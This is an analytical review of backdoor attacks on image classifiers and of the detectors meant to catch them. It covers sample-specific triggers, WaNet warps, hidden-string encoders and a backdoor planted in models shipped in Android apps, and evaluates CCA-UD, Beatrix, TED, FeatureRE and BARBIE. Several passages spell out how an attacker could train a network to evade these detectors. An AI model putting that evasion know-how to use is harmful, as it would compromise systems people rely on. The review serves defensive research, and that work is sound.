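This attack uses the same generator for every picture, with weights that stay fixed after training. The classifier has learned to recognise patterns that fit the picture they appear in, but the fit needn't be exact. When Nguyen and Tran blurred the pictures so heavily that accuracy on clean pictures fell to 35.24%, the attack still succeeded 99.67% of the time.

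### A string hidden in the picture

Li and colleagues train their encoder to hide the string while changing the picture's appearance as little as possible. They train it together with a decoder, which learns to read the string back. The attack needs only the encoder.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on 200 classes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs of objects and animals, with 100,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. They also tested it on recognising 100 people from the celebrity collection MS-Celeb-1M. When they poisoned 10% of the training pictures, the attack success rate was 99.5% on ImageNet and 100% on faces, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than one percentage point on both. Poisoning 2% was enough for a success rate above 95%.

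The string and the encoder stay constant here, and two experiments suggest that the classifier reacts to traces the encoder leaves in any image. In one, Li and colleagues hid the string in 1,000 images of random pixels, unlike anything in either training set, and the classifier assigned at least 99.9% of them to the target class. In the other, they poisoned ImageNet using an encoder trained on faces, and the attack's success rate was 99.4%, almost the same as with an encoder trained on ImageNet.

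### A fixed warp

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) distorts the picture slightly, as if it were printed on rubber and pulled at a few points, instead of adding a pattern. The attacker lays a 4×4 grid of points over the picture, gives each point a small random shift and interpolates smoothly between these shifts. This produces a warping field *M*, which specifies where in the old picture to copy the colour from for each pixel of the new one. The attacker generates *M* once and applies it to every picture.

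The field is the same for every picture, but its effect on the pixels depends on the picture. In a patch of clear sky, neighbouring pixels have nearly the same colour, so shifting them changes little. Along the edge of a wing, the same shift can turn a dark pixel into a bright one.

People find such distortions hard to spot. Nguyen and Tran explained each attack to 40 people, then asked them to sort altered pictures of traffic signs from genuine ones. The participants were wrong 28.0% of the time with warped pictures, compared with at most 7.7% for four older kinds of trigger.

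A network trained only on clean and warped pictures reached a similar success rate, but it had learned small pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp. Neural Cleanse then found a pattern of a few scattered points for the target class and flagged the network. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a "noise mode", in which they warp about 20% of the training pictures using the field *M* with random noise added and keep the correct labels. These pictures contain similar artefacts, so the network can only separate them from the poisoned ones by learning *M* itself.

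With the noise mode, the CIFAR-10 network assigned 99.55% of warped pictures to the target class. It correctly classified 93.55% of pictures with a disturbed warp and 94.15% of clean ones, and Neural Cleanse no longer flagged it. The attack also succeeded 99.33% of the time on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The eight classes in that test were combinations of heavy makeup, a smile and a slightly open mouth, so it did not test face recognition.

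### Why the detectors failed

Li and colleagues tested their attack against six defences and argued that most defences of the time depended on every poisoned picture containing the same trigger. Neural Cleanse, STRIP and SentiNet do depend on this, since they all need a trigger that keeps working when the rest of the picture changes.

Fine-Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean pictures, on the assumption that the backdoor uses separate neurons. Li and colleagues suggest that this holds for a simple repeated patch, which a network can store in a few neurons, but perhaps not for a trigger that differs from picture to picture. When they pruned 20% of the neurons, their attack's success rate stayed above 95%, while that of an attack using a faint fixed pattern blended into the pictures fell below 10%.

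The other two defences were DF-TND and Spectral Signatures. DF-TND computes one perturbation for all pictures and checks whether it raises the score of one class far more than the others. Spectral Signatures looks for poisoned pictures whose feature representations deviate from the rest along one main direction. Li and colleagues report that the attack got past both. They don't state what these two defences assume, but a single perturbation and a single direction suit a shared trigger better than one that varies between pictures.

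### The swap test

Li and colleagues then tested whether each trigger works only on the picture for which the encoder made it. They added to each test picture *x* the noise that the encoder had made for another test picture *x′*, chosen at random. If each trigger worked only on its own picture, the backdoor should have stayed inactive.

When images carried triggers borrowed from other images, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 23.3% on ImageNet, but only from 100% to 98.1% on faces. The attack meets Li and colleagues' definition of sample-specific on both datasets because each image receives its own noise, yet the noise made for one face works on almost any other.

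*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* says that in both this attack and the input-aware one, each trigger is unique and can't be reused on another picture. The input-aware attack comes close to that because Nguyen and Tran trained for it, but Li and colleagues' result on faces contradicts the claim.

The result also weakens the paper's explanation of why the detectors failed. If noise from one face works on nearly all others, then a shared trigger exists, and a method that looks for one could in principle find it. Yet DF-TND and Fine-Pruning failed on faces too. Something else must have helped the attack on faces, possibly the size of the trigger. The noise covers the whole picture, while Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small pattern and SentiNet works best when the trigger is compact.

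Li and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference between the datasets to the similarity of most facial features, which may help what the network learns about the trigger on one face carry over to the next. They leave the question to future work.

A later attack makes it unlikely that the similarity of faces is enough by itself. In *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023) mark a picture visibly, for example by colouring its edges dark red. They then pass it through a network trained to remove such marks, and the network leaves faint traces of them behind. They repeated the swap test on 200 ImageNet classes and on 155 people from MS-Celeb-1M, the collection Li and colleagues used. The table gives their results for coloured edges, the version whose triggers transferred most.

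| Attack | Pictures | Success with the picture's own trigger | Success with another picture's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | ImageNet | 99.5% | 23.3% |
| Li and colleagues | faces | 100% | 98.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet | 99.83% | 0.24% |
| Wang and colleagues | faces | 99.98% | 1.52% |

In all three versions of Wang and colleagues' attack, borrowed triggers worked more often on faces than on ImageNet, which fits Li and colleagues' suggestion. But the rates are tiny, and the two tasks used different networks. How the attacker makes a trigger evidently matters much more to whether it transfers between faces.

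Wang and colleagues don't explain why their triggers transfer so rarely. Unlike Nguyen and Tran, they did not train the classifier on borrowed triggers. Perhaps the classifier learned to recognise an effect that the restoring network has on the whole picture, such as a slight loss of sharpness. Adding the traces from one picture to another would not reproduce that effect. If so, the triggers could score low in the swap test even though all the triggered pictures share a strong common feature, and a detector might still find that feature by looking for something other than a reusable pattern.

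### How exact must the trigger be?

A trigger can be specific in another sense, in that it stops working when someone distorts it. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, call this exclusivity. For a triggered picture, they search for the largest change to the trigger, δ_max, that still activates the backdoor. They compare it with δ_b, the largest change that the range of pixel values allows:

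exclusivity = 1 − (‖δ_max‖ / ‖δ_b‖)^(*r*√*N*),

where *N* is the number of pixels in the trigger and *r* the range of their values. At 0%, the backdoor tolerates any distortion of the trigger. At 100%, only the exact trigger works.

On CIFAR-10, exclusivity was 0% for a fixed patch, 6.18% for the input-aware attack and 21.98% for Li and colleagues' attack. The input-aware trigger therefore tolerates heavy distortion on its own picture, as the blurring experiment also suggested, but it mostly fails on other pictures. Distortion spoils Li and colleagues' trigger more easily, yet it works on almost any face picture. Qiu and colleagues attribute this trigger's higher exclusivity partly to its faintness, which leaves less room to change it.

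A fixed trigger can also be exact. Qiu and colleagues trained a network with a fixed patch plus cover samples containing incomplete copies of it. This raised the patch's exclusivity from 0% to 84.55%, far above that of either sample-specific attack.

### Does WaNet count as sample-specific?

Whether WaNet is sample-specific depends on how the trigger is separated from the picture, which Li and colleagues' definition doesn't specify. The same warp changes different pictures differently, so WaNet is sample-specific if the trigger is the difference in pixel values between the warped picture and the original, but sample-agnostic if the trigger is the warping field, which Nguyen and Tran describe as fixed.

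Researchers disagree about whether WaNet's trigger is sample-specific, and some are inconsistent within a single paper. Wang and colleagues cite WaNet in their introduction as an attack with a fixed or universal trigger, then discuss it under the heading of dynamic, sample-specific backdoors. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023) calls a trigger sample-specific if its appearance depends on the picture, which seems to include a warp. But it lists WaNet only as an invisible attack, while it lists Li and colleagues' attack as both invisible and sample-specific. The Beatrix paper lists three dynamic attacks and leaves WaNet out.

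Neither reading works for every attack. Take the blended trigger that Li and colleagues give as their example of a sample-agnostic one, *G*(*x*) = (1 − λ)*x* + λδ. The difference in pixel values is

*G*(*x*) − *x* = λ(δ − *x*),

which depends on *x*. By that measure the blended trigger would be sample-specific too, and so would a yellow square, which changes dark pixels differently from bright ones. The opposite reading, on which the trigger is whatever the attacker holds fixed, makes every attack sample-agnostic. Li and colleagues never change their string or encoder, and the input-aware attack uses one generator throughout.

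Li and colleagues evidently mean something in between, the pattern the attacker adds to the picture. This definition classifies the blended trigger and their own noise as they intended, but it does not apply to WaNet, which adds no pattern.

How hard the constant is to find matters more to a defender. WaNet's field comes from 16 grid points with two coordinates each, so 32 numbers describe nearly everything the attacker chose. A defender who suspected a warp could at least try to search for them. The input-aware attack uses a generator network, which has far too many weights for such a search. A detector that catches WaNet may therefore still miss the input-aware attack, even if a results table labels both "sample-specific".

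The word "dynamic" is also ambiguous. Mo and colleagues use it for triggers that depend on the picture, but in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) it also covers triggers that the attacker draws at random from a preset distribution. These triggers vary from picture to picture but don't depend on what the picture shows. The Beatrix paper excludes this attack from its tests, partly because the triggers aren't sample-specific.

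### An attack on models in Android apps

Most of these experiments use networks that researchers trained for the purpose. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, tried hidden-string triggers on models that developers had already shipped. They collected 38,387 apps and could extract 89 models from them because many developers store models unencrypted in their apps.

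To attack such a model, they rebuild it in a trainable form. They don't have the original training data, so they gather pictures that match the model's category labels, poison some of them and retrain the model. They then convert it back to the mobile format and replace the original with it. Their success rate was 12.50% higher on average than that of DeepPayload, an earlier attack that adds a separate trigger-detecting branch to the model. Their method leaves the model's structure unchanged, so a defender can't expose it by looking for extra parts.

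The study shows that an attacker can plant a sample-specific backdoor without the developer's data or access to the developer's training, though the attacker still has to get the altered app onto somebody's phone. The trigger is also harder to use than a sticker, because an encoder computes the noise for one particular picture. Wei and colleagues give the example of a security camera that mistakes a rifle for a mobile phone. To cause that mistake, the attacker would probably have to alter the image between the camera and the model, or hold up a prepared picture. Holding up a picture can work for some triggers. When Nguyen and Tran displayed warped pictures on a screen and photographed them with a phone, WaNet still succeeded 96% of the time.

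Wei and colleagues see another advantage for the attacker: anyone who discovers a patch trigger can reproduce it, but reproducing a sample-specific trigger takes the encoder and the secret string. Li and colleagues' swap test suggests that this protection varies with the task. On their face data, someone with one poisoned picture and its original could subtract the original from the poisoned version to get a trigger that works on nearly every face.

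## How do detectors that claim to catch both kinds work?

A detector for source-specific and sample-specific triggers has to rely on a property that all backdoors share, because it can't depend on the trigger working on nearly any picture, as Neural Cleanse, STRIP and SentiNet do. Different detectors use different properties. Guo and colleagues' CCA-UD looks for features that push clean pictures into the target class. Beatrix looks for unusual correlations inside the network, and TED follows a picture from layer to layer. BARBIE measures how strongly the features of one class override those of another.

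The four detectors also differ in what they check and what the defender must supply.

| Detector | What it checks | What the defender needs access to | Clean material |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA-UD | training pictures | the training set and the trained network | a small set of pictures from every class |
| Beatrix | incoming pictures, and which classes are targets | the trained network | 30 pictures per class in the main tests |
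| TED | incoming pictures | the trained network, at many layers | 20 pictures per class on CIFAR-10 |
| BARBIE | trained networks | the trained network | no pictures, but 60 clean networks per dataset in the main tests |

All four read the network's internal values, so none of them works on an online service that returns only predictions.

### CCA-UD

Guo and colleagues assume that the poisoned pictures in a class share features, and that adding these features to a clean picture makes the network assign it to that class. CCA-UD tests this for each class *i* in six steps.

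1. It computes the feature representation of every training picture labelled *i*, at a layer whose outputs are never negative.
2. It reduces these vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
3. It groups the resulting points with DBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense regions.
4. It returns to the full vectors, averages those in each cluster to get the cluster's centroid *r̄*, and subtracts the centroid *c* of known clean pictures from the same class: *β* = *r̄* − *c*.
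5. It adds *β* to the representation of each clean picture from the other classes, replaces negative values with zero, and runs the rest of the network on the result. The misclassification ratio is the fraction of these pictures that the network now assigns to class *i*.
6. It marks the cluster as poisoned if the ratio is at least 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is a threshold set in advance.

DBSCAN counts the points within a fixed distance of each point. Guo and colleagues set this distance to 0.8 for every task. If the count is at least 20, including the point itself, the point is a core point of a cluster, and the cluster grows by adding the neighbours of its core points. Points left outside every cluster are outliers, and CCA-UD treats them as poisoned without further tests.

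Activation Clustering always makes two clusters and flags the smaller one, so it works badly when there are very few poisoned pictures and fails when they outnumber the clean ones. DBSCAN finds the number of clusters itself and can handle clusters of very different sizes. It may split a varied clean class into several clusters, but this does little harm because the detector identifies the poisoned clusters in step 5.

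### A toy example

Suppose a network has three classes and represents each picture by four features, (*a*, *b*, *c*, *z*). The first three features respond to the contents of classes 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and *z* responds to the trigger, whose target is class 3. The class scores are *a*, *b* and *c* + 2*z*, and the network chooses the class with the highest score.

Clean pictures of class 3 have the centroid (0, 0, 4, 0). The attacker poisoned pictures from classes 1 and 2, and their cluster has the centroid (2, 2, 0, 5). The deviation is

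*β* = (2, 2, 0, 5) − (0, 0, 4, 0) = (2, 2, −4, 5).

A clean picture of class 1 has the features (4, 0, 0, 0). Adding *β* gives (6, 2, −4, 5), which becomes (6, 2, 0, 5) after clipping. The class scores are now 6, 2 and 10, so the network predicts class 3. The same happens to a clean picture of class 2, so the misclassification ratio is 100%.

Suppose DBSCAN also finds a cluster of slightly unusual clean pictures in class 3, with the centroid (0.5, 0, 4.5, 0). Its deviation is (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). Adding this to the picture of class 1 gives (4.5, 0, 0.5, 0), with scores of 4.5, 0 and 0.5, so the picture stays in class 1. A picture of class 2 also keeps its class when the deviation is added.

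The poisoned pictures in the example have wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned pictures belong to class 3, so subtracting the clean centroid removes their ordinary features and leaves little except those of the trigger. *β* then works for the same reason.

CCA-UD depends on the clustering step. If DBSCAN put the poisoned pictures in the same cluster as the clean ones, and the poisoned pictures made up 5% of that cluster, *β* would shrink to (0.1, 0.1, −0.2, 0.25). The picture of class 1 would then score 4.1, 0.1 and 0.5 and stay in class 1. In tests by Guo and colleagues, UMAP separated poisoned from clean pictures well at every layer. An attacker who controls training could try to prevent this by making the features of the two groups more similar.

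### Why β may work for source-specific triggers

Guo and colleagues note that *β* can contain features of both the original class and the trigger. They don't explain what this means for a source-specific trigger. The argument below is inferred from the toy example, not from measurements.

The trigger becomes source-specific if the score of class 3 is changed to *c* + 2 × min(*a*, *z*), because the trigger then counts only alongside features of class 1. A class 1 picture with the trigger, (4, 0, 0, 5), scores 4, 0 and 8, and goes to class 3. A class 2 picture with the trigger, (0, 4, 0, 5), scores 0, 4 and 0, and stays in class 2.

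All the poisoned pictures now come from class 1, so their centroid is (4, 0, 0, 5) and *β* is (4, 0, −4, 5). Adding *β* to a clean picture of class 2 gives (4, 4, 0, 5) after clipping. The scores are 4, 4 and 8, so the network chooses class 3. The trigger works only alongside class 1 features, so pasting it alone onto the picture would have failed, but *β* adds those features too. This is an advantage over SentiNet, which transfers only a piece of the image.

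The network might instead detect the combination of trigger and source class in an earlier layer. Then *z* itself would be active only for triggered pictures of class 1, and *β* would carry *z* directly.

The source features can also hinder the detector, because they raise the score of the source class. If the trigger feature were 3.5 instead of 5, adding *β* to a clean picture of class 1 would give scores of 8, 0 and 7, and the picture would stay in class 1. The picture of class 2 would still move to class 3.

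A low threshold makes the argument more plausible. Guo and colleagues describe a poisoned cluster as one whose deviation, *β*, misleads a large portion of the clean pictures. But they chose *θ* so that CCA-UD would flag about 5% of the clean validation pictures, which gave *θ* = 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.95 on faces. A cluster therefore counts as poisoned once *β* misleads 2% of the clean pictures on CIFAR-10, or 5% on faces. On CIFAR-10, the source class supplies about a ninth of the clean pictures outside the target class, assuming equal numbers per class. Even if *β* misled only those, that would be 11% of the pictures, which is above the threshold. With 100 classes it would be about 1%, and CCA-UD would miss the cluster at a 2% threshold.

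For sample-specific triggers, Guo and colleagues base their argument on attacks that process every picture in a particular way, such as by warping it. The network learns to recognise traces of the processing, and these traces play the role of *z*. Li and colleagues' hidden string plausibly fits this account too, since their classifier reacted to the encoder's output even on random pixels. The input-aware attack is a harder case, because its classifier has to detect whether a pattern matches the picture. CCA-UD should still work if the network represents a match by the same feature in every picture, but if the feature varies between pictures, averaging over a cluster could blur the signal.

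### Beatrix

Tang and colleagues' detector, SCAn, looks for a shift in the average representation of a class. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* argues that sample-specific triggers make this shift less informative. It also argues that SCAn is wrong to assume normally distributed features, because about 60% of the features did not follow a normal distribution in a statistical test. Beatrix instead assumes that a triggered picture changes how features occur together, even if their averages stay the same.

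A convolutional layer produces several channels, each of which records how strongly some visual feature appears at each position in the picture. Write these values as a matrix *v*, with one row per channel and one column per position. The Gram matrix is

*G* = *v* *v*ᵀ.

The detector computes each entry by multiplying two channels position by position and adding up the products. An entry is large if both channels respond strongly in the same places.

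Suppose there are two channels and two positions. For a clean picture, both channels have the values (2, 0), so the entry for the pair is 2×2 + 0×0 = 4. For a triggered picture, the channels have the values (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the entry is 2×0 + 0×2 = 0. Each channel has the same average in both pictures, so comparing averages would not reveal a difference.

Beatrix also computes higher-order versions,

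*Gᵖ* = (*vᵖ* (*vᵖ*)ᵀ)^(1/*p*),

where it raises every value in *v* to the power *p* before multiplying. This gives strong activations more weight. The Beatrix paper reports that the false positive rate stopped improving once the orders went up to 4, and most of its tests use orders 1 to 4.

Beatrix judges an incoming picture by comparing its Gram entries with those of clean pictures from the class the network predicts. For each entry, it computes the median and the median absolute deviation over the clean pictures, and accepts values within ten deviations of the median. An entry outside this range adds to the suspicion score according to how far it lies beyond the limit, relative to the limit itself. Beatrix averages these contributions and flags the picture if the average exceeds a threshold, which it estimates by repeatedly holding back some of the clean pictures. The defender might set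 the threshold so that 95% of clean pictures pass.

Beatrix treats every entry separately, so it doesn't have to estimate a large covariance matrix from a few pictures. In one test, eight clean pictures per class were enough to identify the target class. With 30 pictures per class, Beatrix still worked when up to five of them were secretly poisoned.

Once Beatrix has seen enough pictures, it can also look for target classes. It divides the pictures of each class into a suspicious and an unsuspicious group, then measures how much the two differ with a kernel test, which doesn't assume that either group follows a normal distribution. A class whose groups differ far more than those of other classes is probably a target. Like SCAn, this step assumes that most classes are clean. When the attacker made every class a target, comparing classes no longer worked, although the two groups in most classes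 still differed much more than they do in clean classes.

### Where Beatrix's assumption fails

An unusual Gram matrix shows that something in the picture has disturbed the network, but not necessarily that the backdoor is active. With a source-specific trigger, a picture from another class can carry the trigger and still be classified correctly. Mo and colleagues tested Beatrix against SSDT, their attack that is both source-specific and sample-specific. On traffic signs, Beatrix caught every triggered picture from the source class, but it also flagged 62.55% of triggered pictures from other classes, which count as false alarms in this test.

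An attacker who controls training can also try to make the Gram matrices of triggered pictures resemble those of clean pictures from the target class. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* tests this by adding a penalty for the difference. In a CIFAR-10 test at a false positive rate of 1%, Beatrix caught 87.2% of attacks with a weak penalty but only 51.7% with a moderate one. The network's accuracy fell only from 92.7% to 89.8%, and the attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time, which an attacker might well accept. The paper concludes that an attacker who escapes detection also ruins the network, but its results support this only at the strongest settings.

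The number of entries in a Gram matrix also grows with the square of the number of channels, and Guo and colleagues report trouble with very long feature vectors.

### TED

Mo and colleagues designed TED (topological evolution dynamics) to avoid depending on a single layer. A triggered picture of a dog still looks like a dog, so a network's early layers, which respond to shapes and textures, should represent it like other dogs. If the network classifies it as a horse, its representation must move away from the dogs and toward the horses in later layers. A clean picture of a horse should stay close to other horses in every layer. TED assumes that this difference exists whatever the trigger looks like and whichever classes it works on.

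The defender first stores a few clean pictures from each class, along with their representations at many layers. When a new picture arrives, TED

- records the class that the network predicts
- sorts the stored pictures at each layer by their distance from the new one
- notes the rank of the nearest stored picture from the predicted class.

With 200 stored pictures, a clean picture of a horse might produce the ranks 4, 2, 1, 1, 1. At the first layer, three pictures from other classes are closer to it than the nearest horse, and from the third layer on, a horse is always closest. A picture of a dog with a trigger might produce 30, 45, 38, 12, 1, so its nearest neighbour is a horse only at the last layer.

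TED uses ranks because distances at different layers aren't comparable. The layers have different numbers of dimensions, so a distance of 5 may be small at one layer and large at another. But a rank of 1 means the same thing at every layer, that the nearest picture belongs to the predicted class.

TED computes the same sequences for the stored pictures, leaving each picture out of its own comparison. It then fits an outlier detector based on principal component analysis, which learns how the ranks of clean pictures usually vary together. By default, TED sets a threshold that counts 5% of the stored pictures as outliers, and it flags any new picture that scores above that threshold.

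TED handles the case that Beatrix did poorly on, a triggered picture from a class outside the source classes. Such a picture keeps its correct label, so it resembles its predicted class from the start. On traffic signs under SSDT, TED flagged only 0.90% of these pictures and caught all of the successful attacks. It also checks each picture separately, so unlike SCAn, it can catch the first attack.

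Because TED rejects a fixed share of clean pictures, it raises some false alarms even when the network has no backdoor. Mo and colleagues also tried a threshold four standard deviations above the mean, which reduced false alarms on a clean network to under 1% but missed some attacks.

### How an attacker could hide from TED

TED depends on the early layers representing the source and target classes differently. A triggered dog that the network classifies as a truck starts far from the truck images. Two speed-limit signs differ only in their digits, and pictures of two people may also be close together in the early layers, so the ranks could be low from the beginning. Mo and colleagues don't isolate this case, but an attacker who can choose the two classes could exploit it. The network's depth also matters. On a network with only four layers, TED did poorly with the outputs of the convolutional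 layers alone and needed the other layers as well.

Mo and colleagues acknowledge that a future attack could keep triggered pictures among clean pictures of the target class at every layer. They tried three versions of this on handwritten digits. One pulled the triggered pictures towards the nearest members of the target class, another pulled them towards its centre, and a third matched the two groups only at the first few layers. TED caught all the attacks in each version. Sorting gives no smooth signal for training to follow, so an attacker can't train directly against the ranks. All three versions used substitutes for the ranks, and a better substitute might still succeed.

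They also tried relabelling clean pictures of the source class as the target class, which gives the triggered pictures clean neighbours. TED caught every attack until the relabelled share passed 20%. At 50% it missed half of them, but by then the network's accuracy on the target class had also fallen to 50%. Mislabelling on that scale would be easy to notice.

### FeatureRE

A defender who has a trained network but no suspicious images can't use any of these three methods to decide whether to trust the network. Neural Cleanse can search for a trigger without such images, but it missed the input-aware attack.

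*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Zhenting Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes FeatureRE, which searches for triggers using the classifier's internal features rather than pixels alone. For each class, FeatureRE trains a small network to transform clean pictures so that the classifier assigns them all to that class. The transformation may change each picture differently, but a few of the internal features must have nearly the same values for every transformed picture. FeatureRE assumes that a backdoor fixes some of the features even when the trigger varies.

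That assumption suits a warp or a hidden string, but it is less clear that it suits a source-specific trigger. To work on pictures from every class, the transformation must also supply features of the source class, as *β* does in CCA-UD. A search that keeps the pictures recognisable may not allow that.

### BARBIE

Zhang and colleagues designed BARBIE to check trained networks for backdoors without using any pictures. They start from latent separability, the idea that a backdoored network represents triggered and clean pictures differently. Earlier methods measured this difference by clustering or distance, but an attacker can train a network to reduce both measures. BARBIE instead measures how strongly a representation controls the output, because a backdoor must change the output to be useful.

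Their measure is the relative competition score. Let *v_b* and *v_k* be representations of classes *b* and *k* at a middle layer. The score RCS(*b*→*k*) is the smallest fraction *s* for which the network assigns the mixture

(1 − *s*) *v_b* + *s* *v_k*

to class *k*. A high score means that *v_b* is hard to override.

The first toy network, with scores *a*, *b* and *c* + 2*z*, shows how a backdoor shifts the point at which mixing two pictures changes the prediction. For clean pictures of classes 1 and 2, with features (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0, 0), that point is *s* = 0.5. A triggered picture used to represent class 3, with features (4, 0, 0, 5), has a class 3 score of 10. Mixing a clean picture of class 2 into it changes the prediction to class 2 only when 4*s* exceeds 10(1 − *s*), at about *s* = 0.71. When the triggered picture is mixed into the clean one instead, the prediction changes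 to class 3 at about *s* = 0.29.

Zhang and colleagues first measured these scores with real pictures on CIFAR-10. They report class averages of 0.52 and 0.44 for a clean network. With a source-agnostic trigger, the target class averaged 0.65, meaning it was unusually hard to override. With a source-specific trigger, the source class averaged 0.32, so it was unusually easy to override. With the input-aware attack, the target class averaged only 0.17, which they attribute to triggers that work on one picture and have little influence on others. BARBIE therefore looks for scores that are either unusually high or unusually low.

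Their explanation for the source-specific case is incomplete. They say that the trigger easily affects the source class, which explains a low score between the source and the target. But the average covers nine other classes, and one low score can't lower it from around 0.44 to 0.32. The source class must also have had lower scores with classes that the attack did not involve.

### How BARBIE works without pictures

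BARBIE constructs representations from the network itself by searching, for each class *k*, for a vector *v* that makes the later layers predict *k* as confidently as possible. In the toy network, this search would find the trigger feature without any triggered inputs, because increasing *z* raises the class 3 score twice as fast as increasing *c*.

In a real network, the resulting vector may mix ordinary features of the class with those of the backdoor. BARBIE therefore computes a second vector for each class by minimising

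*L*(*v*, *k*) − (*α* / (*m* − 1)) Σ *L*(*v*, *k′*),

where *L*(*v*, *k*) is the error when the correct class is *k*, *m* is the number of classes, the sum runs over all classes *k′* other than *k*, and *α* sets how much the second term counts. This rewards vectors that make every other class unlikely, which should strengthen the features peculiar to the backdoor. BARBIE then mixes the second kind of vector for class *b* with the first kind for class *k*, and computes a score for every ordered pair of classes.

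From these scores BARBIE derives several indicators, including the individual scores, the average for each class, and the spread and shape of the distribution. It finds the normal range of each indicator from networks known to be clean, then widens the ranges to reduce false alarms. It treats a network as suspect if its indicators fall outside the widened ranges. Without the widening, BARBIE wrongly flagged between 16% and 22% of clean networks on the four main datasets.

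### What BARBIE needs instead

Zhang and colleagues describe a defender who has access only to the suspect network, but BARBIE also needs clean networks to set its normal ranges. In their main tests, the ranges came from 60 clean networks per dataset, 30% of the 200 available, and false alarms rose sharply with fewer. A platform that distributes models might be able to collect that many for a common task, but a company that has bought one specialised network probably can't. Training 60 clean networks would require the pictures that BARBIE is meant to work without.

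The clean reference networks also have to resemble the suspect one, because a network trained on different data or with a different design could have unusual scores without having a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues set the amount of widening separately for each dataset, but a defender facing an unknown attack would have to choose it without knowing how many backdoored networks it would miss. BARBIE still worked reasonably well when 10% of the reference networks had backdoors.

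BARBIE is still weakest against source-specific triggers. It caught 84.55% of source-specific backdoors on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, when the trigger was an image filter like those in photo apps. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the widened ranges, which let some backdoored networks pass as normal.

They also built two attacks to evade BARBIE. One made the representations of triggered pictures similar to those of clean pictures, and the other spread them out to make them harder for the search to find. BARBIE caught nearly all of these networks. Both attacks changed where the representations lie, but neither trained the network to produce normal competition scores. An attacker who controls training could add that goal, for instance by penalising mixtures of triggered and clean pictures whose prediction changes unusually early or late. That would be a harder test because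 BARBIE relies on those scores being abnormal in backdoored networks.

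## Why test on CIFAR-10 and face recognition, and what did the tests find?

A detector can look universal just because its designers tuned it to the images they tested it on. Testing it on several different tasks with the same settings makes this less likely. Guo and colleagues first tested CCA-UD on handwritten digits, traffic signs and clothes. To support their claim that it is universal, they then added CIFAR-10 and face recognition, which they describe as more complex and realistic.

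The digit, sign and clothing pictures are 28×28 pixels, and each shows one object. CIFAR-10 pictures are only slightly larger, but they are photographs in which pose and background vary. The face pictures are 315×315 pixels, and the same person can look quite different from one to the next. According to Guo and colleagues, features vary more within a class for faces than for the other tasks.

Because of this variation, the face data tests for false alarms as much as for detection. Many training-set detectors look for a class that splits into separate groups, but clean pictures of one person taken in two different rooms might also form two groups. DBSCAN did split the clean face classes into several clusters, so CCA-UD had to classify those clusters as harmless.

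Faces aren't always harder to classify, however. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a clean network was 97.3% accurate on 100 people but only 85.8% accurate on 200 ImageNet classes. They had aligned the faces and cropped the pictures to the centre, which removes some of the variation. So the difficulty of a face test for a detector depends on how the experimenters prepare the pictures.

### What stayed the same across tasks

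Guo and colleagues used the same clustering settings for all five tasks and reset only the threshold *θ*, adjusting it on known clean pictures. A defender could do the same, because this requires no knowledge of the attack. The researchers chose the clustering settings that performed best in their experiments, so the good results may partly reflect that choice. Choosing the settings on digits alone and using them unchanged on the other tasks would have been a stricter test.

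The table gives the five tasks and CCA-UD's average results. The false positive rate is the fraction of clean pictures in the target class that CCA-UD wrongly flagged.

| Task | Classes | Network | Triggers | Poisoned pictures caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | a small four-layer network | patch, with wrong or correct labels; brightness ramp | 96.6% to 98.3% | about 5% |
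| Traffic signs | 16 | ResNet18 | wave pattern over the whole picture | 96.5% | 5.8% |
| Clothes | 10 | AlexNet | brightness ramp, with correct labels | 100% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | VGG19 | patch; source-specific patch; warp | 99.6% | 0.2% |
| Faces | 12 | Inception-ResNet-v1 | patch | 98.8% | 0.0% |

A detector that works well on one task can fail on another. Beatrix had an AUC of 0.965 on traffic signs but only 0.519 on clothes, barely better than guessing. CCA-UD had an AUC of 0.997 on clothes. Guo and colleagues attribute Beatrix's drop to the network used on clothes, AlexNet, whose feature vectors have 9,216 entries, compared with at most a few hundred for the networks used on digits and signs. They left SCAn out of the clothes comparison because it needed more than seven days to process the data.

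If their explanation is right, the network caused the trouble and the clothing images contributed little. Each task used its own network, so the five tests can't separate the effect of the images from that of the network. Source-specific and sample-specific triggers also appear only in the CIFAR-10 row.

### The tests on CIFAR-10

Guo and colleagues ran three attacks on CIFAR-10, all with wrong labels and a randomly chosen target class:

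- a 3×3 patch on pictures from any class except the target
- the same patch on pictures from a single source class
- WaNet's warp, together with randomly warped pictures that keep their correct labels

They varied the poison share from 9.6% to 45%. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training pictures, so that is about 530 to 4,100 poisoned pictures, or roughly 1% to 8% of the whole training set. Tang and colleagues' source-specific attack on CIFAR-10 used 1,000 mislabelled pictures, a share of about 17%, so the two groups tested similar amounts of poison.

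Guo and colleagues compared CCA-UD with the detectors SCAn, Beatrix, Activation Clustering and Cluster Impurity. Cluster Impurity slightly blurs the pictures in each cluster and checks whether the network now classifies them differently. Blurring can destroy a small patch, so if many predictions change, the cluster is probably poisoned.

With the ordinary patch, every detector except Activation Clustering had an AUC close to 1 at all poisoning rates. Activation Clustering's AUC fell to 0.77 when the poisoning rate was low.

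With the source-specific patch, all five detectors worked very well at shares of 18.6% and above. At 13.4% and below, Activation Clustering and Beatrix fell to about 0.75.

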